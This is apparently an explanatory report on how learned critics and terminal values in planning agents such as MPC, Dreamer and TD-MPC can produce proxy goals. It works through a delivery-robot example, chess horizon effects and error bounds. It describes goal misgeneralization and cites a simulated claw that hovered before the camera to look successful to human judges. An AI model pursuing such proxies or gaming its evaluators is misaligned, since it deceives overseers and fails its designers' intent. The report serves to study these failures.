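# Learned critics and terminal values as sources of proxy goals in planning agents

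## Planning agents, fixed costs and learned critics

A planning agent is a computer system that decides what to do by predicting the results of several courses of action and comparing them. Chess programs and many robot controllers work this way. The agent cannot predict indefinitely, so it stops after a limited number of steps and relies on an estimate of how things would go from there. In many current systems the estimate comes from a critic, a function that the designers train on experience rather than write by hand. Even if the designers specify by hand what counts as good or bad for the agent, a badly trained critic can lead it to pursue something else.

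### The parts of the agent

For a delivery robot that carries parcels along city pavements, the *state* is its situation at one moment: position, speed, nearby pedestrians and battery charge. An *action* is something it can do next, such as braking or turning the wheels. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions.

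The designers also give the robot a function that scores how bad each state is, called its *intrinsic cost*. Suppose it adds 1 point for every half-second the parcel is still on board and 500 for touching a pedestrian. Training never alters this function. Reinforcement learning researchers usually maximise rewards, while control engineers, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, minimise costs instead. The two differ only in sign, but the difference often causes confusion, so this report always defines reward as the negative of intrinsic cost, r(s) = −c(s). Minimising a cost, as engineering papers do, is therefore the same as maximising its negative.

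Rewards that come later usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. He also gives a rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/T describes an agent that expects to go on for about T steps. For a robot that acts every half-second, γ = 0.999 corresponds to a thousand steps, or a little over eight minutes.

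The *value function* puts these pieces together. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward, given that the agent follows a certain policy π:

V(s) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ], starting from s and following π.

If the robot is two minutes from the door and nothing goes wrong, it will lose 1 point on each of 240 steps, so with γ = 0.999 the state has a value of about −213. The same state would have a lower value under a policy that hesitates at every crossing, because a state's value always depends on the policy. The robot isn't given this value function. A *critic* is a trained estimate of it, usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs one number.

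### Why a planner needs a critic

To plan, the robot needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of the next state given the current state and an action. The robot proposes a batch of short action sequences, say six half-second steps each, and runs each one through the world model. It scores the predicted states, picks the best sequence and executes only its first action. Half a second later it observes its new state and plans again. Engineers call this loop *model-predictive control*, and the number of simulated steps, here six, is the *planning horizon* H. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the method often works even with a rough model, because each round starts from a fresh observation.

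The score of a sequence has two parts:

r(s_0) + γ r(s_1) + … + γ^(H−1) r(s_(H−1)) + γ^H V̂(s_H).

Everything before the last term comes from applying the intrinsic cost to states that the world model predicts. The last term contains the *terminal value*, the critic's estimate V̂ for the final simulated state, which stands in for everything after the horizon. Apart from the discounting, the full objective is the one Murphy gives for model-predictive control.

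Suppose the robot drops the last term. At a junction, the left turn leads into a closed courtyard and the right turn leads to the customer's street. The parcel is still on board after three seconds of simulation either way, so the two plans have the same cost and the robot has no basis for choosing between them. Hatch and Boots (2021) call such decisions myopic in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, and explain that an accurate value function at the end of the simulation lets the controller reason, in effect, over an infinite horizon. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) identifies the ideal choice as the optimal value function, which is the value function of the best possible policy.

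Computation is one limit on how far ahead the robot can simulate. If it has five options at each step, six steps allow 15,625 sequences, and thirty seconds of travel, or 60 steps, allow 5^60, a number with 42 digits. Practical planners sample sequences instead of trying them all, but simulating each one still takes time. A conventional world model computes each predicted state from the previous one, so the H steps of a trajectory have to run one after another, as *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) observes.

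Errors also build up along this chain, because each prediction treats the previous predicted state as fact. How quickly this degrades a forecast varies considerably between models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models over increasing lengths and found that error grew exponentially in one of them, MoSim, which had been accurate over short spans. The other three held up better, possibly because they lose information along the way and fall back on general patterns of motion. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared an ordinary step-by-step model, which took up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, with a model built to predict the whole span at once. The step-by-step model was more accurate for spans of up to about one second, and the other was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds.

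A planner adds up scores along the whole simulated path, so errors in the predicted states accumulate in the total. If each step adds a small error ε to the predicted state, the state is off by about kε after k steps, and the errors summed over H steps come to roughly H²ε/2. A scoring function that is off by ε at each step adds only Hε. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound of this form, quadratic in the horizon for errors of the transition model and linear for errors of the reward model. A given planner may do much better than the bound, and the proof assumes that the reward model responds smoothly to small changes in the state.

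Accurate one-step prediction also does not guarantee good planning over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a world model, whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven, on a navigation task called TwoRoom. The more accurate models planned better when goals were nearby, but the two most accurate did worse than a random-action control when goals were distant. The study covered only one task and three models, and one of the accurate models did occasionally reach a distant goal, so the result is a reason for caution rather than a general rule. The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the known remedies for accumulating error and concludes that several help but none eliminates it. Short horizons are therefore likely to remain common for some time, and they require some way to score the state where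 each plan ends.

A terminal cost can come from a map instead of a trained network. Hatch and Boots used a conventional path planner that searches backwards from the goal and builds a tree of points, each labelled with its remaining distance. The controller calculates its terminal cost from the nearest branches, or treats it as infinite if no branch is within reach. The designer can also require the simulated path to end in a safe state, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recommends as a guard against greedy plans. These methods suit problems with a known goal and a usable map. For other problems, designers tend to train a critic, although Hatch and Boots consider it typically infeasible to learn an accurate value function over a robot's entire state space. If they are right, a critic's accuracy will normally vary from one region of that space to another.

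At the opposite extreme, the robot could act on its learned policy alone, without simulation. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared this option, a horizon of zero, with longer horizons on a robot arm. Performance improved as the horizon grew, because planning made up for part of the error in the value function.

### Wrong cost, wrong model, wrong critic

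A planning agent of this kind can misbehave because its intrinsic cost is wrong. The delivery robot drives through flower beds because its designers forgot to include damage to them in the cost. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences. They cite a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to human judges to have succeeded.

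The world model can be wrong even when the cost is correct. For example, if the robot has never been on ice, it may predict that it will stop in half a metre and instead slide into a bollard.

The critic may also be wrong when both are in order. Suppose every address in the training district had a wheelchair ramp at the entrance. Whenever the robot was near a ramp, it was about to deliver its parcel, so the critic learned to assign high values to ramps. In a new district, the customer's house has steps and the neighbour's has a ramp. The robot avoids the pedestrians but stops at the neighbour's house.

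Scoring the behaviour on the intrinsic cost that the robot's designers gave it helps to tell these cases apart. The robot in the flower bed scores well, because it delivers early and incurs no penalty for the tulips. The robot at the neighbour's ramp scores badly, because it incurs a one-point penalty every half-second while it sits there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) uses the same test to separate a misspecified reward from a misgeneralized goal. The slide on ice also scores badly, but there the fault shows up within seconds, when the robot's predicted and actual positions disagree. A critic's mistake can take longer to show up, because its estimate covers minutes of travel that the planner never simulated.

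These faults overlap somewhat. Some designers train the critic on trajectories that the world model has imagined, so errors in the model can end up in the critic. Many systems also use a trained network to predict the reward, and that predictor can be wrong even when the reward itself is right. The division is still useful, and the architecture proposed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun includes it by separating an untrained intrinsic cost from a trainable critic. From here on, we assume that the intrinsic cost is exactly what its designers meant and study the third fault, the one in the critic.

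Which part is at fault matters because the repairs differ and can work against each other. Ngo and colleagues consider a planner that scores its simulated trajectories with a learned reward model. If the planner fails through clumsiness, a better world model should help. If the reward model has a systematic bias, a better world model may do harm, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing. Their example concerns a reward model, but the reasoning also applies to a critic, whose estimate enters the same sum. For example, a robot with a better model of crowds and kerbs would reach the neighbour's ramp sooner.

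### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues study agents deployed *out of distribution*, that is, in situations unlike those of training. They define goal misgeneralization as what happens when such an agent gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one it was trained on. They call the training reward the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioural objective. In their best-known demonstration, an agent trained to fetch a coin at the far end of a video-game level mostly ran to the end even after they had moved the coin. A *proxy goal* is something that accompanied low intrinsic cost in training and that the agent seems to pursue even where the two no longer occur together.

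They name two preconditions:

- The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences that fall apart in a new setting.
- Some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training and come apart from it afterwards. The agent did well in training, so whatever it was pursuing must have tracked the reward there.

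Langosco and colleagues regard both conditions as necessary and not hard to satisfy, since real tasks call for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The two conditions together are not sufficient, because an agent trained under both may still learn the intended goal. The outcome then depends largely on whether the network and the training method make the intended goal or a proxy easier to learn.

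The paper distinguishes goal misgeneralization from incompetence, which it calls a failure of capability generalization. A robot that spins on the spot in the new district has also failed, but it is not heading anywhere. To make this distinction precise, the paper compares two explanations of an observed path. One treats the system as an agent and calculates how probable the path would be if the system were pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions. The other treats the system as a device that follows some policy with no goal behind it. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

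They checked this on a small grid. One path led reliably to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For another path, where the starting point had moved and the policy got stuck, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the method does not extend far beyond such small examples. It is hard to say which reward functions to include as candidates, and the computation soon becomes intractable. For larger environments, researchers have to propose a plausible proxy and test whether the behaviour fits it.

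Incompetence causes accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can, in principle, use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its understanding of the environment's dynamics, and its goals to its understanding of the reward. A planning agent handles these largely in separate components. The delivery robot dodges pedestrians because its world model predicts their movements and its intrinsic cost penalises collisions, all within three seconds, but where it goes depends heavily on the critic. The first precondition therefore applies mainly to the world model and the second mainly to the critic.

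The video-game agents' policies were networks that mapped the screen directly to an action, and the critic served only to train them. A planner like the robot, by contrast, uses its critic at every decision.

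## How much of a plan the terminal value decides

In compact form, the planner's score for a candidate action sequence is

Σ γ^k r_k (for k = 0, …, H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H).

Here r_k is the reward at the k-th simulated state. The critic's estimate discounts later rewards only back to the last simulated state, so the factor γ^H discounts the estimate from there to the present. El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon and colleagues (2026) use this objective in *MODIP*, except that a trained network predicts the rewards. They point out that many planners use a terminal term that scores the last state together with the action the agent's policy would take there. Their own policy needs many rounds of computation to produce an action, and running it at the end of every candidate plan would be slow, so their critic scores the state alone.

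### The critic's share of the score

Suppose the agent earns the same reward r at every step forever and the critic is accurate. With discount factor γ, the whole future is worth r/(1 − γ), and the part after the H-step horizon contributes γ^H r/(1 − γ), so the terminal term makes up a fraction γ^H of the score. That is 95.6% for γ = 0.997 and H = 15, and 97% for γ = 0.99 and H = 3. The share is also high for the delivery robot, even though it stops losing points when the parcel arrives. Two minutes from the door, its expected loss is 213 points, and about 207 of those (97%) fall after the end of its three-second simulation.

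Simulating more steps reduces the terminal value's share slowly. At γ = 0.997, halving the share takes about 231 steps, and errors in a learned world model may well make the simulation unreliable before then. *Dynamic Horizon Value Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dreamer, an agent covered in the next section, failed to learn a simulated running task when its simulations were 30 steps long.

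*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) tested how far a terminal value alone can guide an agent. A simulated humanoid had to stand up from the floor, and the planner used an accurate physics simulator to look 64 steps ahead, about half a second. The researchers first trained a critic in the ordinary way, then removed the rewards from the planner's objective, so that it ranked plans only by the critic's estimate for the final state. The humanoid still stood up consistently. A greedy procedure using the same critic did badly, and the researchers concluded that the critic was approximate and not good everywhere. The longer search evidently got past some of the critic's errors.

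### Differences between end states

The terminal value can make up a large share of a plan's score and still have little influence on the choice, because the planner only compares plans. If the critic's estimate is 50 too high at every state, each plan's score rises by 50γ^H and the ranking stays the same.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the plan a planner chooses is worse than the best available one by at most twice the largest error in any candidate's predicted cost. The proof also gives a tighter limit, the error for the chosen plan minus the error for the best plan, so an error that is the same for every candidate cancels out. The paper is about errors in world models, but the proof relies only on the planner picking the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it also holds for a critic's errors.

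A constant error can still do harm if the task can end within the horizon, because the planner adds the critic's estimate only to plans that leave the task unfinished. For example, when the robot is two steps from the door, delivering loses 2 points and ends the task. Loitering for six steps and stopping one step short of the door loses 6 points, and delivering from there would lose 1 more. If the critic's estimates are 10 points too high everywhere, it values that last state at +9 instead of −1. Loitering then scores about +3 and delivering −2, so the robot loiters, and it makes the same choice when it replans half a second later.

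When the error varies between end states, even a small one can change the decision. Suppose γ = 0.997 and H = 15. Plan A earns 2 within the horizon and ends in a state that the critic values at 100. Plan B earns nothing within the horizon and ends in a state valued at 103. B's advantage in terminal value, discounted to the present, is 3 × 0.956 = 2.87. This is more than the 2 that A earns, so the planner chooses B. If B's end state is also worth 100, the critic's estimate was 3% too high, and the agent loses 2 points by choosing B. An error of 2.1 would have been enough to change the choice. A planner that compares many plans also tends to find the ones whose end states the critic overrates, as a later section discusses.

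Small percentage errors in the critic matter because a value adds up rewards over a long period. If the reward is between 0 and 1 per step, a state can be worth up to 333 at γ = 0.997, but 15 simulated steps can earn at most 14.7. A critic that overrates one end state by 15.4, or 4.6% of the maximum, can cancel the difference between earning full reward throughout the simulation and earning none.

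The same arithmetic protects the agent against large costs that fall within the horizon. A plan in which the robot hits a pedestrian loses 500 points. The robot would choose that plan only if the critic overrated its end state, relative to the alternatives, by about 503 points, which is more than twice the cost of the whole two-minute trip. Plans without a collision all cost about 6 points during the simulation, so the critic's estimates largely determine which of them the robot follows. A collision four seconds from now would fall outside the horizon, so its intrinsic cost affects the robot's choice only as far as the critic has learned to predict it.

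### A bound on the loss

These examples concern single decisions. We can bound the loss over the agent's whole future if the world model is perfect, the planner always finds the best-scoring sequence, and the critic is always within ε of the optimal value function V*. Let T be the one-step lookahead operator, so that (TV)(s) is the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus γ times V at the next state. Looking ahead doesn't change an estimate that is already right, so TV* = V*. The bound then follows in three steps.

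1. Each step of lookahead shrinks the critic's error. If V̂ is within ε of V*, then TV̂ is within γε of it, because T multiplies the estimate by γ before adding it to the reward. After H−1 steps the error is at most γ^(H−1) ε. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this property, called contraction, in its own proofs.
2. A planner that simulates H steps and executes only the first action makes the same choice as one that looks a single step ahead and scores the next state with T^(H−1)V̂. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, treats model-predictive control in this way, with all the later steps serving to improve the terminal estimate.
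3. If a one-step planner's estimates are off by at most δ, it may overrate the state it chooses by δ and underrate the best one by δ. It therefore loses at most 2γδ per decision. Summed over all future decisions with discounting, the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). *Plan Online, Learn Offline* gives this bound and notes that in some problems the loss actually reaches it.

Putting δ = γ^(H−1) ε into the last formula gives 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

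With γ = 0.997 and H = 15, the bound is about 637ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 333, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.52, which is 0.16% of the maximum value. Few people would expect a neural network to be that accurate at every state. Bringing the bound down to 10ε would take a horizon of about 1,400 steps.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* also states a much smaller bound for planning over several steps, 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H), which is about 43ε here. The proof assumes that the agent's next H steps follow the plan it has just optimised. This is true of an agent that executes all H actions before planning again, so the critic's error enters only once every H steps. The proof doesn't cover an agent that replans after every action, because that agent may depart from each plan before completing it.

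The smaller bound also makes the generous assumption that the model is perfect. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates it with two terms for model error, one for wrong rewards during the simulation and one for the value of a wrongly predicted final state. If rewards are at most 1 and values at most 333, the second term is about 47 times the first at γ = 0.997 and H = 15. In this worst-case bound, then, model error affects the plan mostly through the terminal value.

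Planners often do far better than such bounds suggest. For example, suppose a trolley at position x should return to 0. A push of u moves it by u, each step costs x² + u², and there is no discounting. The lowest possible total cost is 1.618x². Suppose a planner looks one step ahead and uses the terminal cost Kx². With K = 1, which is 38% too low, the total cost is 1.667x², only 3% above the minimum. Halving the error in K reduces the excess to 0.5%.

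Bertsekas explains this by showing that one-step planning amounts to a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated linear approximation. If the starting point is close enough to the solution, the error after a step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. A longer horizon helps by improving the starting point. With K = 0, a planner that looks one step ahead never pushes the trolley, and the cost grows without limit, but looking two steps ahead brings the cost to within 3% of the minimum.

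Bertsekas argues that the same behaviour holds well beyond simple linear systems, and that with discounting and finitely many states and actions, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however bad the critic is. But for a neural network in a large environment, it is hard to establish that the critic is close enough or the lookahead long enough. The trolley's terminal cost also has the right shape and is wrong by the same proportion everywhere, whereas a critic that overrates wheelchair ramps is wrong in particular places. As the two plans above show, one such error can change a decision.

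### Evaluation functions in game programs

Game programs had to rely on terminal estimates long before robots did, because no program can search a whole game of chess. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that learned to score the positions at the end of its search. The score was a weighted combination of features such as piece advantage, mobility and control of the centre, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program*. Samuel supplied the features, and the program learned the weights and their signs from experience. After 8 to 10 hours of play, it was better at checkers than he was. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* later reported a scoring method that Samuel thought much superior to the weighted sum, although the program still could not outplay masters.

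Chess programs of the following years had a characteristic fault, which Berliner (1973) named the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. It arises because the program stops searching at some depth and evaluates the position there as it stands. For such a program, Berliner (1974) writes in *Chess as Problem Solving*, "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function".

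In Berliner's main example, a black pawn is about to advance and trap White's bishop. The program searches three moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. If it retreats the bishop at once, the pawn advances within those three moves and the evaluation registers the loss. The program therefore tries giving away a pawn first. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search stops just before the trapping move. The evaluation checks only for captures, and because none wins the bishop, it counts only the pawn as lost. On the next turn the threat is still there, so the program offers a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, until a position in which they were well ahead became hopeless.

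He also describes a positive form, in which a program takes a small gain now because a larger one lies beyond its search. In one position, White can advance a pawn immediately and win a knight for it. Making two quiet bishop moves first would let the pawn become a queen without allowing Black to trade the knight for it, but a three-move search is too short to find this.

Some programs of the time searched their preferred line two moves further to check whether a threat had really gone away. Berliner pointed out that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out, and that moving the horizon does not remove the problem. He proposed applying the same rules to the analysis at the end of the search as to the search itself.

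An accurate critic would remove the effect, because its estimate would include the loss of the bishop whether or not the search reached it. A trained critic does so only for the losses it has learned to predict. Suppose the robot's intrinsic cost also includes 10 points for bumping down a kerb, the customer lives across the road, and the critic has learned nothing about kerbs. Crossing now adds 10 points within the robot's simulation and subtracts 6 by bringing it six steps closer to the door. Waiting adds nothing for the kerb, because the critic leaves the kerb out of its estimate. Waiting therefore scores about 4 points better, and the robot stands at the kerb indefinitely. With a horizon of 12 steps, it would cross this kerb, but not one that added 20 points.

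Later game programs combined trained evaluation with extensive search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and other games, has a neural network that evaluates positions and can also propose a move directly. Bertsekas reports that it plays much better when it searches than when it uses the network's moves alone. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, also played much better when it simulated games from each position. He thinks long lookahead contributed more to the chess programs' success than the quality of their evaluators. This is good evidence that search can compensate for an imperfect critic. However, a chess program is given the exact rules, so its predictions don't get worse as it searches deeper. An agent with a learned world model lacks that advantage.

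### Terminal costs designed for stability

The idea of planning over a short moving horizon with an estimated cost at the end goes back to the 1960s, according to Bertsekas, but the control engineers who did the early work on model-predictive control gave little thought to training that estimate. They were mainly concerned with stability, which Bertsekas defines as the total cost staying finite from every starting state.

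Write J(x) for the terminal cost at state x, the negative of a critic's value. Without discounting, the planner is guaranteed to be stable if at every state

J(x) ≥ min over actions u of [ cost of u at x + J(next state) ].

In every state x, some action must be available whose immediate cost, plus the terminal cost of the state it leads to, is no more than the terminal cost J(x). Applying this inequality from one state to the next shows that the agent's actual total cost never exceeds the J of its starting state.

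The kerb-blind critic does not meet this condition at the kerb. If it estimates the remaining cost there as d points, crossing adds more than d, and waiting adds a point without getting any closer. For the trolley, the condition holds whenever K is at least 1.618. The trolley still behaved well at K = 1, where the condition fails, so the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

A convenient way to satisfy the condition is to take a policy that already works and use its total cost as J. Computing this cost exactly can require long simulations, but *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* (2021) shows that, under suitable conditions, the policy's cost over a finite number of steps is enough to guarantee stability and bound performance.

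*Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) also builds on an existing policy. It proves a bound on how much the planner's long-run cost can exceed that policy's cost. The bound is zero if the designer weights the terminal cost heavily enough relative to how steeply the policy's value can change between states. Because the guarantee is relative to the existing policy, the planner could still perform badly if that policy does.

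These results do not easily apply to the agents in this report. Bertsekas warns that his notion of stability may mean little when the agent discounts the future. For the robot at γ = 0.999, standing at the kerb forever has a total discounted cost of 1,000 points, which is finite, so even that behaviour is stable by his definition. With a discount factor in front of its last term, the inequality would still cap the agent's actual cost. But it has to hold at every state the agent can reach, and ordinary critic training only reduces the error on states in the training data.

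## How Dreamer and TD-MPC train and use their critics

Dreamer and TD-MPC are two families of agents that learn both a world model and a critic from experience. Both train the critic partly on its own estimates for later states. Dreamer uses its critic to train a policy and then acts from the policy alone. TD-MPC also uses its critic when choosing actions. Before every action, it searches over short action sequences and scores each one by adding the critic's estimate for the final state to the predicted rewards along the way.

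### Dreamer's training loop

Besides a world model and a critic, Dreamer has an *actor*, a network that serves as its policy. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced the agent for tasks such as making a simulated figure walk, with camera images as its only input. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. Both versions repeat the same basic steps:

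1. Dreamer draws recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards from its memory. The world model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, which serves as the state.
2. Dreamer imagines a trajectory from each of these states. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next compressed state, and the two alternate for 15 steps. In the 2019 version, each update used 50 sequences of 50 states, which makes 2,500 imagined trajectories.
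3. A reward predictor, which has learned from the recorded rewards, estimates the reward at each imagined state. The critic estimates each state's value.
4. Dreamer combines these predictions into a target, called a lambda-return, for every state on the trajectory.
5. It adjusts the critic so that its estimates move closer to the targets.
6. It adjusts the actor so that its actions lead to higher lambda-returns.

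Meanwhile, the actor collects new experience in the environment, and the world model trains on all the experience gathered so far. The 2019 version of Dreamer alternated between 100 updates and one episode of acting.

### Lambda-returns

There are several ways to build a target for the critic. Dreamer could take the predicted reward for a single step and add the critic's estimate for the next state, or it could add up all 15 predicted rewards before turning to the critic. The short version depends heavily on the critic, while the long one is more exposed to errors in the world model. A *lambda-return* is a weighted average over all the lengths. As Hafner and colleagues defined it in 2019, it satisfies

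R_t = r_t + γ [ (1 − λ) V̂(s_(t+1)) + λ R_(t+1) ].

Here r_t is the predicted reward and V̂ is the critic's estimate. At the last imagined state, the return is the critic's estimate. λ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values give more weight to longer returns. With λ = 0.95 and 15 steps, the one-step return has a weight of 5%, the full 15-step return has 49%, and the average length is just under 11 steps. DreamerV3 also multiplies the part in brackets by a prediction of whether the episode continues, so that rewards and values after the episode ends don't count.

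Training a critic on targets that contain its own estimates is called *bootstrapping*, and it spreads errors as well as knowledge. Suppose the delivery robot is 21 steps from the customer's door, loses 1 point per step and does not discount. It imagines three steps along its route, and the third brings it to a neighbour's wheelchair ramp. The correct values of the three states it passes through are −20, −19 and −18. The critic gets the first two right but overrates the ramp by 6 points, at −12. Working backwards with λ = 0.95:

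- The return at the third state is −12.
- At the second state it is −1 − 12 = −13, where −19 would be correct.
- At the first state it is −1 + 0.05 × (−19) + 0.95 × (−13) = −14.3.
- At the starting point it is −1 + 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × (−14.3) = −15.6, where −21 would be correct.

The target for the starting point is therefore 5.4 points too high, although the robot has earned nothing at the ramp. Predicted rewards can correct the mistake over time. If Dreamer also imagines the robot waiting at the ramp, the robot loses a point with every step, and the targets there fall below the critic's estimate. But this only happens if Dreamer imagines enough trajectories in which reaching a ramp doesn't lead to a delivery.

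How much of the target comes from the critic? In the previous section, the terminal value made up 95.6% of a planner's score for a constant reward r, γ = 0.997 and 15 steps. DreamerV3 uses these same settings, with λ = 0.95. In its lambda-return, the weight on each predicted reward is γλ ≈ 0.947 times the weight on the one before, so the rewards contribute

r (1 − 0.947^15) / (1 − 0.947) ≈ 10.5r

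out of a total of 333r. An accurate critic supplies the remaining 96.8%. Its share is higher than in the planner's score because the average also includes returns that turn to the critic after only a few steps. States later on the trajectory have fewer predicted rewards ahead of them, and the critic's share averages 98.1% over the 15 states that have at least one. In the 2019 version, which used γ = 0.99, the share at the starting state is 89.9%.

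Each target contains so little reward that a critic needs many updates to correct an error. If the critic overestimates every state's value by the same amount, a 15-step lambda-return retains 96.8% of that error. Even if the critic matched these targets exactly each time, halving the error would take about 22 rounds.

In the video game Minecraft, where DreamerV3 learned to mine diamonds, the agent acts 20 times a second, so 15 imagined steps cover three-quarters of a second. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. The agent earns a reward for each of 12 items along the way, but the next one is usually well beyond the imagined steps, so the actor can learn to work towards it only through the critic. All the agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

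DreamerV3 has several features that keep the critic stable:

- Its critic predicts a probability distribution over returns, whose average serves as the value, because returns can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.
- A penalty keeps the critic's predictions close to those of a slowly changing average of its past versions.
- The critic starts out predicting zero everywhere, because large random predictions at the start had delayed learning.
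- The critic also trains on recorded trajectories with their actual rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

### From the critic to the actor

The original Dreamer (2019) trains its actor by calculating how a small change in each action would alter the later imagined states, and with them the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates. It then adjusts the actor to raise the returns. DreamerV3 instead samples actions, making an action more likely if the resulting lambda-return exceeds the critic's estimate for the state and less likely if it falls short. A bonus for varied actions keeps the actor exploring.

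Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 acts in the environment by sampling each action from the actor "without lookahead planning". Its planning takes place during training, and the critic affects behaviour only through the actor. Deleting the critic from a finished agent would therefore not change its behaviour, and correcting the critic would have no effect until the designers trained the actor again. A delivery robot built this way could turn towards the neighbour's ramp without estimating the ramp's value, because its training had made that turn likely. In this respect, Dreamer is closer to the coin-collecting video-game agent of Langosco and colleagues than to a planner that uses its critic at every step.

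### Imagining with and without a critic

In the 2019 paper, Hafner and colleagues tested how much the critic contributes by comparing Dreamer with two alternatives on 20 simulated control tasks. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. One alternative had an actor but no critic, so it maximised only the rewards within the imagined steps. The other was PlaNet, an earlier agent with the same kind of world model but no actor or critic, which searches for actions online. The researchers trained all three agents with imagination horizons of different lengths. With 20 steps, Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 tasks and tied on the other four. It also performed well with short horizons, and its results depended less on the horizon length.

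The methods without a critic succeeded only on tasks that call for immediate reactions, such as walking. In the paper's main comparison, after 5 million steps of experience, PlaNet scored 945 at making a figure walk, close to Dreamer's 962. But it scored only 3 at swinging up a pendulum, where Dreamer scored 833, and 6 at getting a one-legged hopper to stand, where Dreamer scored 924. Over all 20 tasks, PlaNet averaged 333 and Dreamer 823. PlaNet also lacks a trained policy, and Hafner and colleagues made it repeat each action for the same number of steps in every environment, whereas earlier work had chosen the number separately for each one. The gap is therefore not due to the critic alone, and the actor without a critic is the fairer comparison.

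The choice of horizon still matters with a critic, as Dreamer's failure with 30 imagined steps on the running task of Wang and colleagues showed. This is compatible with the 2019 results because a critic can make up for rewards beyond the horizon, which is most useful when the horizon is short, but can't repair bad predictions within it. With 30 steps and λ = 0.95, returns longer than 15 steps carry 46% of the weight, so errors late in the simulation considerably affect the target.

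Wang and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the horizon separately for each state. Their agent uses its world model to reconstruct the image it has just observed, then computes returns of every length from both the original and the reconstruction. It averages the returns for the three lengths at which the two versions agree best. With up to 30 imagined steps, this agent still learned a fairly good running policy, and it tended to select short horizons. Its training objectives also differed from Dreamer's, so choosing horizons this way may not explain the whole improvement. The evidence on Dreamer's sensitivity to the horizon comes from five runs per horizon on one task.

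### Dreamer 4 and predicted rewards

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the environment from training altogether. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It did so in three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict video from earlier frames and the players' actions. It is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use.
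2. Hafner and colleagues added two small output networks, or *heads*. The policy head learned to imitate the players' actions, and the reward head learned to predict rewards. The world model continued to train.
3. They added a value head, which is Dreamer 4's critic, and trained it together with the policy head on trajectories that the world model imagined. They froze the transformer during this phase. Training it as well brought small benefits but cost more computation.

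The value head learns to predict lambda-returns, with γ = 0.997 as in DreamerV3. Every reward in those returns comes from the reward head, which is itself learned, unlike a fixed intrinsic cost. Hafner and colleagues used event labels in the recordings to define 20 tasks, each with a reward for completing it. The reward head learned to predict these rewards on recorded play, and the value head then learned from the reward head's outputs on imagined play. If the reward head mistakes a stone pickaxe for an iron one, the critic learns to value making stone pickaxes, and it could estimate the real reward poorly even if it estimates the predicted reward perfectly.

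Designers who had a fixed cost function could apply it directly to each imagined state, if the state contained the information it needed. This would remove the reward head's errors but not the errors in the imagined states. In Dreamer 4's predictions, for example, inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. A correct function that checked the inventory for an iron pickaxe could still reward an imagined one that the agent had never made.

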